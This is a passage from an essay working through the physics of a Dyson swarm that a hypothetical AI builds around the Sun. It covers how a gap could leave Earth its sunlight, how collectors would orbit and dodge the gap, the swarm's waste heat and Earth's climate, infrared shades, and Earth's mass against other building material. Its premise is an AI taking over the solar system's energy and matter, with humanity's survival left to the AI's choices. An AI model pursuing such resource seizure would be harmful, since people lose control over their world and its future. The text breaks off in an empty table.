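The band's area grows only in proportion to its width, but it starts out much larger. A band that extends one gap radius above and below a sphere's equator covers a share of the sphere equal to the gap's radius divided by the sphere's radius. At Mercury's distance, that is 429,000 km divided by 57.9 million km, or 0.74%. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $1.3 billion. At Venus's distance, the band would cover 0.19% of the sphere.

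Both corrected figures are new calculations, as nobody seems to have published a proper treatment of the gap a swarm must leave for a planet. The closest published geometry is in Lacki (2025). *Ground to Dust* examines how long alien swarms around other stars would survive, and considers planet-sized objects built to attract attention by passing in front of their star. Distant astronomers can see such an object cross the star only from a zone around its orbital plane, whose angular width is twice the star's radius divided by the object's distance from the star. For an object at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the zone is about 1.4° wide. The band for Earth can be narrower because Earth is much closer than a distant observer. Multiplying the zone's width by (1 − r/d), where r is the object's distance from the Sun and d is Earth's, and adding Earth's own width gives 0.85°, which is the 0.74%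 band expressed as an angle.

### Why free orbits cross the gap

The band is wider than Drescher thought, and collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't stay out of it. Every free orbit, including Earth's, lies in a flat plane through the centre of the Sun. Two different planes through the Sun's centre always meet in a line, so a collector in a tilted orbit would cross Earth's plane twice per orbit. A collector at Mercury's distance would take 88 days to go around, so it would cross every 44 days. One orbiting in Earth's plane would never leave the band.

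Sunlight pushing straight outwards on a collector wouldn't keep it out of Earth's orbital plane. McInnes (2026) notes in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* that a large mirror's orbit stays in one plane if gravity and light pressure both act along the line to the star. That plane still passes through the Sun, so it crosses Earth's. A tilted mirror could push itself sideways out of its orbital plane, but every collector in the swarm would have to keep doing this permanently. The passive mirrors that Drescher hoped to use with the empty band would soon drift across it.

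A moving gap lets collectors cross Earth's orbital plane as long as they cross outside the gap. But Soares and Yudkowsky explain in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that collectors closer to the Sun than Earth have to orbit faster than Earth to avoid falling inward. A gap at Mercury's distance would have to move at about 11.5 km per second to stay between Earth and the Sun. Freely orbiting collectors there travel at about 48 km per second, so they would keep passing through it.

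A collector going straight across the middle of the gap would take about five hours, or six and a half if it orbited in Earth's plane and in the same direction as Earth. Collectors in that plane would have to cross the gap every 116 days. But most of the swarm would be on tilted orbits, and a tilted collector would enter the gap only if it crossed Earth's plane when the gap was there. Only 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the collectors would be in the gap at any moment, and a typical crossing would last about four hours, so the average collector would enter it about once in thirty years.

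Careful timing could prevent even these meetings. At 0.48 AU a collector circles the Sun exactly three times a year. In a ring of collectors on a steeply tilted orbit at that distance, the same stretch of the ring would meet the gap every year, and the AI could leave that stretch empty. No collector would have to turn or dodge, although the pull of the planets would slowly upset the timing. But the empty stretch would be about 0.5% of the ring, which is roughly the share that a permanent band would waste at the same distance and much more than the light lost through a moving gap.

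### Turning edge-on and steering

The simplest remedy is for each collector to turn edge-on while it crosses the gap, since a thin sheet seen from the side blocks almost nothing. The average collector would be out of use for about four hours every thirty years. This is the same fraction, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, as the gap itself, so the swarm would lose very little extra energy.

The swarm would also lose some sunlight just before and after the gap, while its collectors turned. If each one took an hour to turn edge-on and another hour to turn back, the total loss would be about a fifth larger than if they turned instantly. Faster turning would reduce this extra loss. Spinning wheels inside each collector could turn it without using propellant, although a very large, flimsy sheet might have to turn slowly to avoid tearing or folding.

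The collector would also have to line up with Earth, not with the centre of the Sun. Near the rim of the gap, the rays bound for Earth come from the edge of the Sun's face on the same side and slant inwards at about 0.7° to the line from the Sun's centre. A sheet aligned with the Sun's centre could still block about 1% of the light passing through that spot, which is about as much dimming as Earth could comfortably tolerate.

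None of this looks difficult for an AI that could build the swarm. Lacki points out that circular orbits of the same size around a star must cross, as any two great circles on a globe do. If a swarm has too many crossing rings, its collectors have to pass through the spaces in other rings, and each needs navigation and propulsion to time its crossings. He describes a safer arrangement of rings at slightly different distances, but it leaves most of the swarm's space empty. A crowded swarm would probably have steering already, so instructing collectors to turn edge-on in the gap would add little. Dealing with collectors that fail and stop responding to instructions is part of maintaining the swarm.

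Drescher suggested giving the collectors solar cells and ion thrusters so that they could move out of the way. A ring's crossing point stays in the gap for about 21 hours, so a collector heading for the middle would have to arrive about 10 or 11 hours early or late. The collector moves at 48 km per second, and speeding up or slowing down by only about 20 metres per second would be enough if it did so a year in advance. It would need a further change of about 20 metres per second afterwards to return to its old orbit.

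But the collectors would run out of propellant. An ion engine that expels its propellant at 30 km per second would use about 0.13% of a collector's mass for each dodge. At one dodge every thirty years, the collector would use more than half its mass within about 20,000 years, a tiny fraction of the Sun's remaining life. The AI could keep delivering propellant, but collectors that turned edge-on instead of dodging wouldn't need those deliveries. Dodging collectors would also need empty space to move into, and the stretches of orbit on either side of the gap would already be full.

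Thrusters could not keep a collector in pace with Earth permanently. At Mercury's distance, a collector that circled the Sun only once a year would move far too slowly to stay in orbit unless something cancelled about 94% of the Sun's gravity. A rocket would have to supply a change of speed of about 1,200 km per second every year, 25 times the speed of the original orbit, and no supply of propellant could sustain that for long.

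### Collectors light enough to keep pace with Earth

Sunlight could do the job without propellant if the collectors were light enough. Light carries momentum equal to its energy divided by the speed of light, c. A surface that absorbs light receives that momentum as a push, and a mirror that sends the light straight back receives twice as much. The blogger canmom uses this to work out how light a mirror must be to hover over the Sun without orbiting. Write L for the Sun's luminosity, M for its mass, G for the gravitational constant and σ for the mirror's areal density, its mass per square metre. Then, for each square metre,

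push from sunlight = L ÷ (2πcr²), and pull of gravity = GMσ ÷ r².

Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so r cancels when they are set equal, and the mirror balances at any distance from the Sun if

σ = L ÷ (2πcGM) ≈ 1.53 grams per square metre.

McInnes gives the same figure. Wright gets about 0.8 grams, which he compares to the thinnest gold leaf, because his surface absorbs light and so receives half the push that a mirror would. The two figures are easy to mix up. Canmom's result was twice Wikipedia's, apparently because Wikipedia's source had calculated the weight for a perfect absorber but described it as a perfect mirror.

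A mirror slightly too heavy to hover could orbit very slowly, because sunlight would cancel most of the Sun's pull. For it to circle once a year at distance r from the Sun, the remaining pull has to be (r/d)³ of the full pull, where d is Earth's distance. At Mercury's distance this is 0.387³, or 5.8%, so sunlight has to cancel the other 94.2%. Dividing the hovering mirror's 1.53 grams per square metre by 0.942 gives about 1.6 grams per square metre. At Venus's distance the mirror could weigh about 2.4 grams per square metre, and at 0.99 AU about 50.

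These mirrors could leave a gap without turning or changing course, but only if the entire swarm consisted of them. A mirror on a tilted orbit would cross Earth's plane twice a year, but always at the same distance ahead of or behind Earth, because its orbit takes exactly a year. Seen from a point moving around the Sun in step with Earth, it would keep tracing the same figure of eight, as some communications satellites do when seen from the ground. The AI could choose the tilts and positions so that none of these paths ran through the gap. An ordinary collector added to the same layer would still pass through the gap from time to time.

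McInnes finds that a small mirror's distance from its star is unstable in a narrow range of very slow orbits, close to hovering. Near a star, light from the edges of the star's face hits the mirror at an angle and pushes a little less effectively. If the mirror drifts outwards, the push grows relative to gravity and carries it farther away. By his condition, mirrors that circle the Sun once a year are comfortably outside this range at Mercury's distance, and would become unstable only at about 0.1 AU. Even a stable mirror would drift along its orbit if something nudged it, so the gap would still need some supervision.

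The weight limit is a more serious difficulty. Aluminium at the limit of 1.6 grams per square metre would be only about 0.6 thousandths of a millimetre thick. That is plausible for a bare mirror. McInnes, citing an estimate by the engineer Eric Drexler, says that aluminium still reflects at a thickness of 15 millionths of a millimetre. A film that thin would weigh only about 2.5% of the limit, leaving the rest for a frame and controls.

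But a mirror that reflects sunlight straight back at the Sun collects no power. It would have to tilt to send the light to a power station, and tilting weakens the outward push and adds a sideways one. A solar panel that absorbed all the light would have to weigh half as much as the mirror, about 0.8 grams per square metre including wiring and structure. Drescher's post describes a swarm built from Mercury with mirrors of 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about 2,400 times the limit for a mirror that keeps pace with Earth. At that weight, sunlight would barely affect their orbits. To make the swarm keep pace with Earth, the AI would have to design all of it differently, though it would need far less material.

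The two remedies also don't combine well. A heavy collector can turn edge-on without disturbing its orbit, because it hardly depends on light pressure. The very thin mirrors need that pressure to hold them up, and after four hours edge-on, one would be falling towards the Sun at about 500 metres per second.

Hovering mirrors could keep Drescher's permanent band empty, because they need not cross Earth's plane. The AI could station them above and below the band and forgo 0.74% of the light. canmom warns that a hovering mirror would sink if it turned slightly away from the Sun and would blow outwards if it were slightly too large, so it would have to adjust itself constantly. McInnes found that a swarm of them could in principle steady itself if it were dense enough for the inner mirrors to dim the light reaching the outer ones. A mirror that drifted outwards would then be pushed less and fall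 back. His model is simple, and he notes that light scattered between the mirrors could undo the effect under some conditions.

### Catching the light that misses Earth

A moving gap at Mercury's distance would let out about 5 × 10²¹ watts, of which Earth would receive 1.7 × 10¹⁷. An AI that surrounded the Sun to harvest its energy would have reason to look for a way to capture the rest.

One idea is to close the gap and send Earth its light by other means. In the online question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, someone asked what would happen to Earth if a moderately "nice" AI left it alone but turned the rest of the solar system into a Dyson sphere. The asker knew of no standard answer, but mentioned a commenter's suggestion that such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to Earth using few of its resources.

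Lighting Earth with mirrors in the swarm instead of through a gap would not save much sunlight. No arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make reflected sunlight look brighter than the surface of the Sun, so to give Earth full daylight, the mirrors would have to fill as much of the sky as the Sun does now. Mirrors at Mercury's distance, on the side nearest Earth, would have to cover about the same area as the gap, and most of their light would also miss Earth.

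Lamps or lasers don't have this limit, because the AI would first turn the sunlight into electricity and could then make a beam narrow enough to hit only Earth. If a fifth of the sunlight it used came out as light in the beam, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output, some 6,000 times less than the gap. But Earth would depend on the beam for all its daylight, whereas a gap would let sunlight through for as long as the collectors stayed out of it.

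A second layer of collectors near Earth would keep real sunlight and waste even less, by catching light that passes through the inner gap but would miss the planet. At 0.99 AU, 1.5 million km from Earth, the light from a gap at Mercury's distance has spread into a patch about 2.2 million km in radius. The second layer would have to cover this patch except for an opening 13,300 km in radius, just over twice Earth's radius. The light lost would drop from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output to 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, the same as for a complete sphere at 0.99 AU, but the second layer would need only about 0.035% of the area of the main swarm.

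The opening shrinks as the layer moves closer to Earth. At 150,000 km, the loss would be about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Collectors beyond Earth would need no opening, since they could not shade the planet, and they could catch all the light that missed it. The loss would then be the share of sunlight that hits Earth, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is Yudkowsky's figure.

Keeping a second layer in place would be easier than keeping pace with Earth from Mercury's distance. Collectors at Earth's own distance from the Sun already circle it once a year, whatever they weigh. Those a little nearer the Sun would normally overtake Earth, but at L1, a point 1.5 million km from Earth on the sunward side, Earth's gravity holds an object back just enough to keep it in step with the planet. The SOHO solar observatory has worked around L1 since 1996. The balance there is unstable, so spacecraft have to correct their positions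 now and then. The second layer's collectors would also have to steer, because Earth's gravity strongly affects orbits out to about 1.5 million km, and most of the layer would be within or just outside that distance.

Averaged over the patch, each square metre of the second layer would receive about 350 watts of sunlight, compared with about 9,100 for the main swarm. An AI still building its swarm would therefore get about 26 times as much power per square metre by adding collectors near the Sun. Once the main swarm was complete, hardly any other sunlight would be left to catch, so the second layer would be worth building if its material had no better use. However, its collectors would give off heat much closer to Earth than the main swarm's would.

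## The swarm's waste heat

The main swarm would handle about 73,000 times as much energy as a second layer of collectors near Earth, and it would emit nearly all of that energy as infrared. If it emitted this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight. An AI that left a gap for sunlight but ignored the heat would still make the planet uninhabitable.

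### Why the heat has to leave

When a solar collector powers a computer, all the energy the chips use becomes heat, which the computer must shed to avoid melting. The same is true of factories, lamps and almost anything else that uses power. Batteries only delay this. Wright points out that the Sun gives off enough energy in about 30 million years to pull itself apart against its own gravity, and pulling the planets apart would take far less energy. A swarm that kept storing what it caught would eventually fly apart, so a lasting swarm must give off energy as fast as it catches it.

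Some of the energy could leave in forms physicists call work rather than heat, such as laser beams that push probes towards other stars, or antimatter. Sunlight carries entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which the swarm can't destroy and a laser beam can't carry off, so the waste heat has to remove it. A joule of heat from a cold radiator carries more entropy than a joule from a hot one, so large, cold radiators would let the AI turn more of the sunlight into work. Wright calculates that a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun could export at most 97% of the energy as work, with its radiators at 160 kelvin (−113 °C). The same formula gives about 95% for a sphere at Mercury's distance.

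If the AI used all the energy inside the swarm, the radiators would have to give off the Sun's entire output as heat. Their temperature would then depend only on the swarm's distance from the Sun, r, measured in AU:

temperature = 394 kelvin ÷ √r.

This temperature is about 120 °C at Earth's distance from the Sun and 360 °C at Mercury's. An AI that mainly wanted to compute would be close to this case, because computers turn almost all the energy they use into heat.

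The AI might build the swarm inside or outside Earth's orbit. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, also by Wright, finds that a builder with little material does best by placing it as close to the Sun as the machinery can withstand, so the first collectors would probably be well inside Earth's orbit. Cooler computers need less energy for each operation, which is a reason to build farther out, but doubling the rate of computing that way takes 16 times as much material.

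### A swarm inside Earth's orbit

Heat from an inner swarm spreads out just as sunlight does now. At 1 AU it amounts to 1,361 watts per square metre, or about 340 when averaged over Earth's whole surface. Earth reflects 30% of sunlight but hardly any infrared, because water, ice and clouds are almost black at those wavelengths. With the gap open, the planet would absorb its usual 240 watts of sunlight per square metre plus about 340 watts of infrared, a total of 580.

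The runaway greenhouse starts when a planet has to shed more than about 280 watts per square metre, less than half of that total. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the limit applies to heat that has to escape from the ground, and the air would absorb much of the swarm's infrared high up. But even if the swarm's infrared warmed the ground only as much as it would warm bare rock, without any added greenhouse warming, the ground would average about 64 °C, before counting the effect of the extra water vapour that such warm air would hold. The upper ocean would initially warm by about 3 °C a month.

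Waste heat would become a problem long before the AI finished the swarm. If a watt of infrared warms Earth about as much as a watt of absorbed sunlight, a swarm that caught 0.7% of the Sun's output would heat Earth as much as a 1% increase in sunlight, which is probably the most that today's farms and forests can stand. At about 7%, it would add as much heat as the 10% increase in sunlight that sets off a runaway greenhouse effect in Leconte and colleagues' model.

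Exporting work wouldn't solve the problem either. Even at the theoretical efficiency limit for Mercury's distance, the 5% of the Sun's output left as waste heat would add about 18 watts per square metre to Earth. That is equivalent to a 7.5% brighter Sun, and Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model warmed by 8 °C when the Sun brightened by only 4.4%.

If the AI left no gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach Earth, the swarm's waste heat would still warm the planet. A planet that absorbs 340 watts of infrared per square metre settles at an average of about 278 kelvin, or 5 °C. People who discuss Dyson swarms usually expect Earth to freeze, and some expect it to cool almost to the temperature of empty space, because they count the sunlight Earth would lose but not the heat it would gain.

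That is the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates. Today's ground is about 33 °C warmer than the equivalent figure because of the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, but the air impedes the infrared that carries the heat back out. It impedes incoming infrared in the same way. If air absorbed and gave off all infrared equally well, it would end up at about the same temperature from top to bottom, so the ground would also be near 5 °C. But about a third of the infrared from a surface at 360 °C has wavelengths that clear, dry air lets through, and this part would reach the ground directly.

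Earth would therefore be dark, with some ice, but its oceans might stay mostly liquid. The poles would be colder than average. Spreading ice would not speed up the cooling as it does in sunlight, because ice absorbs infrared about as well as water does. There would be little weather, because the air would be warmed from above and so would not rise. A climate model built for this case might give an average temperature several degrees higher or lower.

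One estimate that has circulated online gives Earth an average temperature of −60 °C, assuming that two-thirds of the Sun's energy comes back out of the swarm as heat. By the same energy balance, that share would give about −22 °C. Earth would reach −60 °C only if about a third came out as heat and the AI exported the rest as work. At the theoretical limit for exports, Earth would fall to about −140 °C. A deep freeze could therefore happen if the AI beams most of its energy away or keeps its heat off Earth for some other reason, but it probably wouldn't if the AI uses the energy to compute and doesn't control where the heat goes.

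Plants, including the world's forests, would die in either case. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) imagines people living on the outside of a sphere around a small dead star. They would be warm enough but have no daylight, so they would need lamps or pipes that bring light through from the inside. People on Earth would be in much the same position.

The swarm's waste heat would also affect Earth during construction. For every 1% of the sphere they covered, randomly arranged collectors with no gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the sunlight Earth absorbs by 2.4 watts per square metre but add 3.4 watts of infrared, so the planet as a whole would absorb slightly more energy than before. Coverage of 6% to 11% would freeze Earth if dimming were the only effect, but with the added infrared it probably would not, unless the collectors sent their heat elsewhere.

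### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

A swarm beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would heat the planet from all sides. A complete sphere can lose heat to space only from its outer surface, so that surface must give off the Sun's entire output. At a distance of r AU, this is 1,361 ÷ r² watts per square metre. The inner surface is at about the same temperature, so it radiates about as much inward, and every square metre of Earth's surface would receive that amount. A sphere just outside Earth's orbit would therefore add 1,361 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, about four times as much as a swarm at Mercury's distance.

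*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) concludes that only a sphere of solar panels extending beyond Earth's orbit could let life survive on Earth while keeping the panels cool enough to work well, and that even this sphere would need some system for controlling the planet's temperature. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a smaller sphere would either get too hot for the panels or take too much of Earth's sunlight. A gap in the sphere would solve the second problem, so Peters's conclusion is too strong for an AI willing to leave one. Heat engines or mirrors could also withstand higher temperatures than solar panels.

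The study's most quoted figure is that a complete sphere would warm Earth by 140 °C. Universe Today gives it without the sphere's size, but Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?* places the swarm near Earth's orbit, and a simple energy balance is consistent with that. A black, airless Earth would absorb 340 watts per square metre today, which would keep it at 278 kelvin. A sphere at 1 AU would add 1,361 watts per square metre, bringing the total to five times today's. Temperature rises with the fourth root of absorbed power, so it would increase by a factor of 1.495, to 416 kelvin, which is 138 °C warmer. If Earth instead starts at its actual surface temperature of 15 °C and reflects 30% of its sunlight, the sphere must be at about 1.2 AU to warm it by 140 °C. The figure therefore applies to a sphere between about 1 and 1.2 AU from the Sun.

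The estimate of 140 °C of warming is probably too low for the real Earth, because the calculation leaves out the water vapour that a warming ocean would put into the air. In climate models, Earth loses its oceans well before it warms that much.

| Arrangement | Sunlight Earth absorbs | Infrared Earth absorbs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Swarm at Mercury's distance, no gap | 0 | 340 | 340 |
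| Swarm at Mercury's distance, with a gap | 240 | 340 | 580 |
| The same, exporting 95% of its energy as work | 240 | 18 | 258 |
| Complete sphere just outside Earth's orbit | 240 | 1,361 | 1,600 |
| Complete sphere at 2.13 AU | 240 | 300 | 540 |
| Complete sphere at 24 AU | 240 | 2.4 | 242 |

*Watts per square metre of Earth's surface, assuming that nothing shields the planet and that the outer spheres are black.*

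Peters also proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 AU that would produce 4% of the Sun's output as electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. According to pv magazine, its panels would cover 22% of the sphere, so they would turn about 18% of the light that hits them into electricity. That is plausible, since he puts the limit at 25% for a sphere at 1 AU with panels at around 400 kelvin.

The 3 °C of warming depends on how the panels shed their heat. Each square metre of panel at 2.13 AU receives 300 watts of sunlight and must shed about 245 of them as heat. If half went inwards, panels filling 22% of the sky would add about 27 watts to each square metre of Earth, and a simple energy balance gives 7 or 8 °C of warming. Warming stays under 3 °C only if the panels send no more than about a fifth of their heat inwards. This fits pv magazine's description of the design, in which the grey panel facing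 the Sun radiates poorly and a black surface on the outside radiates most of the heat.

Even then, 3 °C looks optimistic. It corresponds to about 10 extra watts per square metre, roughly what Earth would absorb from 4.4% more sunlight. Haqq-Misra and Wolf got 8 °C from that increase because their model includes water vapour and clouds. Infrared that the air absorbs high up might warm the ground less than sunlight does, so the warming is probably between 3 °C and 8 °C.

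Panels that radiate poorly on the inside wouldn't reduce the heat reaching Earth if the sphere were complete. A surface that emits little infrared also absorbs little, so the infrared the panels did emit would reflect around the inside until it was as intense as if the walls were black. In a partial sphere, it escapes through the openings. A complete sphere of ordinary collectors would need a radius of about 24 AU, between the orbits of Uranus and Neptune, to limit the added heat to 1% of the sunlight Earth receives. Its area would be about 3,800 times that of a sphere at Mercury's distance.

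In theory, the AI could avoid this with one-way optics. Wright's analysis of Dyson spheres as work extractors relies on optical circulators, devices that send light entering one port out through another and never back the way it came. Collectors with circulators could take in sunlight from the inside and release all their heat on the outside, so none of it would reach Earth. Wright offers this as proof that physics allows such a design, but the proof doesn't show that the design could be made to work for all infrared wavelengths over an area billions of times that of Earth.

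The AI could also refrigerate the planet. It would have to enclose Earth in an insulated shell that let sunlight in, and pump out the heat that Earth now radiates into space, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If the surrounding sphere were at 394 kelvin, the pumps would need at least 6.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Real pumps might need several times more, which would still be comparable to the sunlight Earth receives.

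*On the possibility of the Dyson spheres observable beyond the infrared spectrum* (2018) considers a harder case, a living space at 300 kelvin inside a sphere at 1,000 kelvin, with a metre of graphene between them. Its figures imply that if the living space were as large as Earth's surface, about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's output would leak through as heat. That is about 5,000 times the sunlight that Earth receives, though the study describes it as a tiny fraction. The pumps that removed this heat would need more than twice as much power as the leak itself. Graphene is one of the best conductors of heat known, so it is close to the worst choice for the wall. An ordinary furnace lining would let through roughly 10,000 times less heat.

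A nested swarm would heat Earth from both sides. Wright finds that nesting doesn't help computers that are as efficient as physics allows, but does help activities that use up energy, such as keeping living things alive, because an outer layer can reuse the heat of an inner one. His example has five spheres, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin. Around the Sun, the hottest would be at about 0.15 AU and the next at 1.7 AU, with Earth in between. Earth would absorb about 340 watts per square metre from the inner sphere and 460 from the outer one.

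### Turning the heat aside

Earth is easier to protect from an inner swarm, because all the swarm's heat comes from one part of the sky and the planet can still cool itself towards the rest. The AI would have to block about 99% of the swarm's infrared. The remaining 1% would add 3.4 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by nearly 3 °C if it had the same effect as sunlight. If infrared absorbed high in the atmosphere has only about 60% of that effect, blocking 98% would be enough. An AI that wanted to keep Earth's climate as it is would aim to block more than 99%.

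The AI could try to keep the swarm's waste heat away from Earth at the source, with radiators that send none in its direction. At any moment, about 31% of the collectors in a swarm at Mercury's distance have Earth above their horizon. Seen from the nearest collectors, Earth is less than a hundredth of a degree wide. In principle, if all these collectors kept their heat out of a patch of sky 1° across, they would run very slightly hotter, and the swarm would lose less than a millionth of its output.

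To keep Earth habitable, each collector seen from Earth would have to glow less than 1% as brightly as a black surface at the same temperature. Polished metal is about 1% to 3% as bright, so the AI would have to put mirrored baffles in front of the radiators and keep the baffles cooler than the radiators. The baffles would also have to turn to follow Earth as each collector orbited the Sun. If one collector in a hundred got stuck and radiated freely toward Earth, those collectors alone would use up the whole swarm's heat allowance.

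A single shade near Earth would need an area about 2,500 times Earth's surface to hide the swarm. The AI could put it at L1, 1.5 million km sunward of the planet. From Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would be a disc 46° across, about 85 times as wide as the Sun. To hide it, the shade would need a radius of 1.5 million km × 0.42 (the tangent of 23°), or 630,000 km, plus about 7,000 km to shade the edges of the planet too. That makes a disc about 640,000 km in radius, with an area of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ square metres.

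The shade would have a central opening 13,300 km in radius to let sunlight through, the same size as the opening in a second layer of collectors at that distance. Some infrared from the part of the swarm just outside the gap would also come through, but only about 0.04% of what Earth would receive with no shade.

The shade should be a mirror. A black sheet would absorb the swarm's heat, along with the stray sunlight around the gap, and radiate half of it from the side facing Earth. Much of that would miss the planet, because a warm sheet radiates in all directions, but Earth would still receive about 13% as much heat as it would without the shade. A sheet of aluminium reflects about 97% of the infrared and 91% of the sunlight, so by the same reasoning it would let through about 0.8%, which is just good enough. A second sheet behind the first would reduce this considerably. The James Webb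 Space Telescope's sunshield has five layers for the same reason.

The farther the swarm is from the Sun, the larger the shade must be and the smaller the gap can be. A swarm at 0.1 AU would need a shade only about 157,000 km in radius but a very wasteful gap. One at Venus's distance would need a much smaller gap but a shade about 1.6 million km in radius.

Its mass depends on how thin the AI could make it. At 0.8 grams per square metre, Wright's figure for a black sheet that sunlight can just hold up, it would weigh 10¹⁵ kg. If it were made of mirrors at 3.92 kilograms per square metre, as in one published design for the swarm, it would weigh 5 × 10¹⁸ kg.

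The light end of this range wouldn't work at L1, because the infrared and sunlight together would push a mirror of 0.8 grams per square metre outwards about three times as hard as the Sun's gravity pulled it in. Heavier sheets would still feel some push, and to keep pace with Earth they would have to be somewhat closer to the Sun, where the shade must be larger to hide the swarm. Thinner sheets therefore weigh less per square metre but need a larger shade. For flat mirrors facing the Sun, the lightest combination is about 70 grams per square metre at 2.4 million km from Earth, with a radius of about a million kilometres. This shade would weigh roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ kg, as much as a rocky asteroid 50 km across. Slanted mirrors would feel less push, so a shade made of them might be lighter.

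A complete swarm of the 3.92-kilogram mirrors at Mercury's distance would weigh 1.65 × 10²³ kg, so the shade would take about a millionth as much material. The same share of Arnault's fortune is a little over $200,000. Apart from repairs, the shade's material would be needed only once, whereas the light that escapes through the gap is lost continuously. The shade wouldn't reduce the swarm's output, because it would deflect only waste heat from energy the swarm had already used.

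If the AI built a second layer of collectors to catch the sunlight that misses Earth, the layer could also serve as the shade, since it would be more than three times as wide. But its collectors would have to be shiny on the side that faces Earth, with a few sheets of foil behind them. If they were black on both sides, they would absorb the swarm's infrared as well as the sunlight and radiate half of that heat toward Earth, which would then receive nearly half as much heat as it would with no shade.

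The AI would need the shade early, since the heat starts to matter once the swarm catches about 0.7% of the Sun's output. A swarm that size, made of the same heavy mirrors, would weigh about 10²¹ kg, and the shade would add 0.02% to that mass.

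## Earth's mass against the rest of the solar system

Earth has a mass of 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg, mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and an AI that kept the planet habitable would have to leave almost all of it in place. Earth is about 36 times as massive as the swarm of heavy mirrors at Mercury's distance, and millions of times as massive as the shade that would protect Earth from the swarm's heat. How much the AI would lose depends on what other material it could build with.

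### Earth's share of different totals

Earth has three millionths of the Sun's mass, according to *Numbers about the solar system III*, a reference page from IMCCE, the French institute for celestial mechanics. The eight planets have a total mass of 2.67 × 10²⁷ kg, based on the masses listed by the University of Rochester. Earth accounts for 0.22% of that and Jupiter for 71%.

Neither total is a good measure of the available building material, because the Sun and Jupiter are mostly hydrogen and helium. Hydrogen is a good fuel, but an AI couldn't make mirrors or computers from these two gases alone. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), Lacki raises the same difficulty for Dyson's artificial biosphere, since its walls would probably need heavy elements. Astronomers use this term for everything heavier than helium, including carbon and oxygen.

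The easiest heavy elements to reach are in the rocky bodies: Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, the Moon and the asteroids. Their combined mass is about 1.19 × 10²⁵ kg. Earth makes up half of that and Venus another 41%. All the asteroids together have about 3% of the Moon's mass.

The giant planets hold a far greater mass of heavy elements than Earth, but nobody knows exactly how much, because researchers have to infer each planet's composition from its gravity. For Jupiter, *Giant planet interiors and atmospheres* (2024) gives 18 to 45 Earth masses, depending on the model. One family of models in *Study of Jupiter's Interior* (2024) gives 23.5 to 25.5. The estimate depends partly on how heat moves through the planet, and *The fuzzy cores of Jupiter and Saturn* (2024) reports that some models reach 60.

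Estimates for Saturn are a little closer together. *Formation of Giant Planets* (2025) reports 19.1 ± 1 Earth masses, based on gravity data and the planet's vibrations. *Saturn's Formation at the Carbon Dioxide Iceline* (2026) gives 16.5 to 26 from other models, and 24 to 32 from a method it describes as possibly overestimating the total.

Uranus and Neptune are smaller but consist mainly of heavy elements. *Icy or rocky?* (2025) finds that hydrogen and helium make up 11% to 23% of Uranus and 10% to 19% of Neptune. That leaves about 12 Earth masses of heavy elements in Uranus and 14 to 15 in Neptune.

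The lowest estimates for all four planets add up to about 60 Earth masses and the highest to about 120, so Earth would be between 0.8% and 1.7% of the total. The more usual estimates add up to about 70 Earth masses, which makes Earth's share about 1.4%.

The Sun contains more heavy elements than all the planets put together. *Solar chemical composition* (Amarsi and Grevesse, 2026) puts them at 1.40% of its outer layers by mass, compared with 1.60% in another recent compilation. If the whole Sun had the same composition as its outer layers, it would contain about 4,700 to 5,300 Earth masses of heavy elements.

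| Total | In Earth masses | Earth's mass as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 333,000 | 0.0003% |
| Heavy elements in the Sun | 4,700 to 5,300 | 0.02% |
| All eight planets | 447 | 0.22% |
| Heavy elements in the giant planets | 60 to 120 | 0.8% to 1.7% |
| Rocky planets, Moon and asteroids | 2 | 50% |

These shares would change if the AI needed particular elements, for example if it built mainly with iron, which is about a third of Earth. According to *The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (2025), iron is only 0.13% of the Sun, less than oxygen (0.67%), carbon (0.28%) or neon (0.21%). The Sun still contains about 430 Earth masses of iron. Earth's iron would be 0.07% of that amount, more than three times Earth's share of the heavy elements in general.

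An AI that built with carbon would have much less use for Earth, which is probably well under 1% carbon. Saturn's atmosphere has nearly ten times as much carbon, relative to hydrogen, as the gas the Sun formed from. If that ratio held for all of Saturn's hydrogen, the planet would contain about two Earth masses of carbon, hundreds of times what Earth has.

The amount of rock is harder to estimate, because much of the heavy material in Uranus and Neptune could be water. *Icy or rocky?* finds that the rock-to-water ratio could be anywhere from 0.04 to 3.92 in Uranus and from 0.20 to 1.78 in Neptune, so the two planets together could hold as little as 3 Earth masses of rock or as much as 19.

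### What it costs to take a planet apart

An AI has to spend energy to lift matter off a planet. Throwing one kilogram from the surface so fast that it never falls back takes half the square of the escape speed. Earth's escape speed is 11.2 km per second, so the first kilogram takes about 63 million joules, or 63 megajoules. Later kilograms take less, because the planet's gravity weakens as it shrinks. For a planet of uniform density, the average is three-fifths of the cost of the first kilogram, and the total, called the binding energy, is

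binding energy = 3GM² ÷ 5R,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and R is its radius. For Earth this is 2.2 × 10³² joules, or 38 megajoules per kilogram. The Sun gives off that much energy in just under a week.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Heavy elements (Earth masses) | Average energy per kilogram | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
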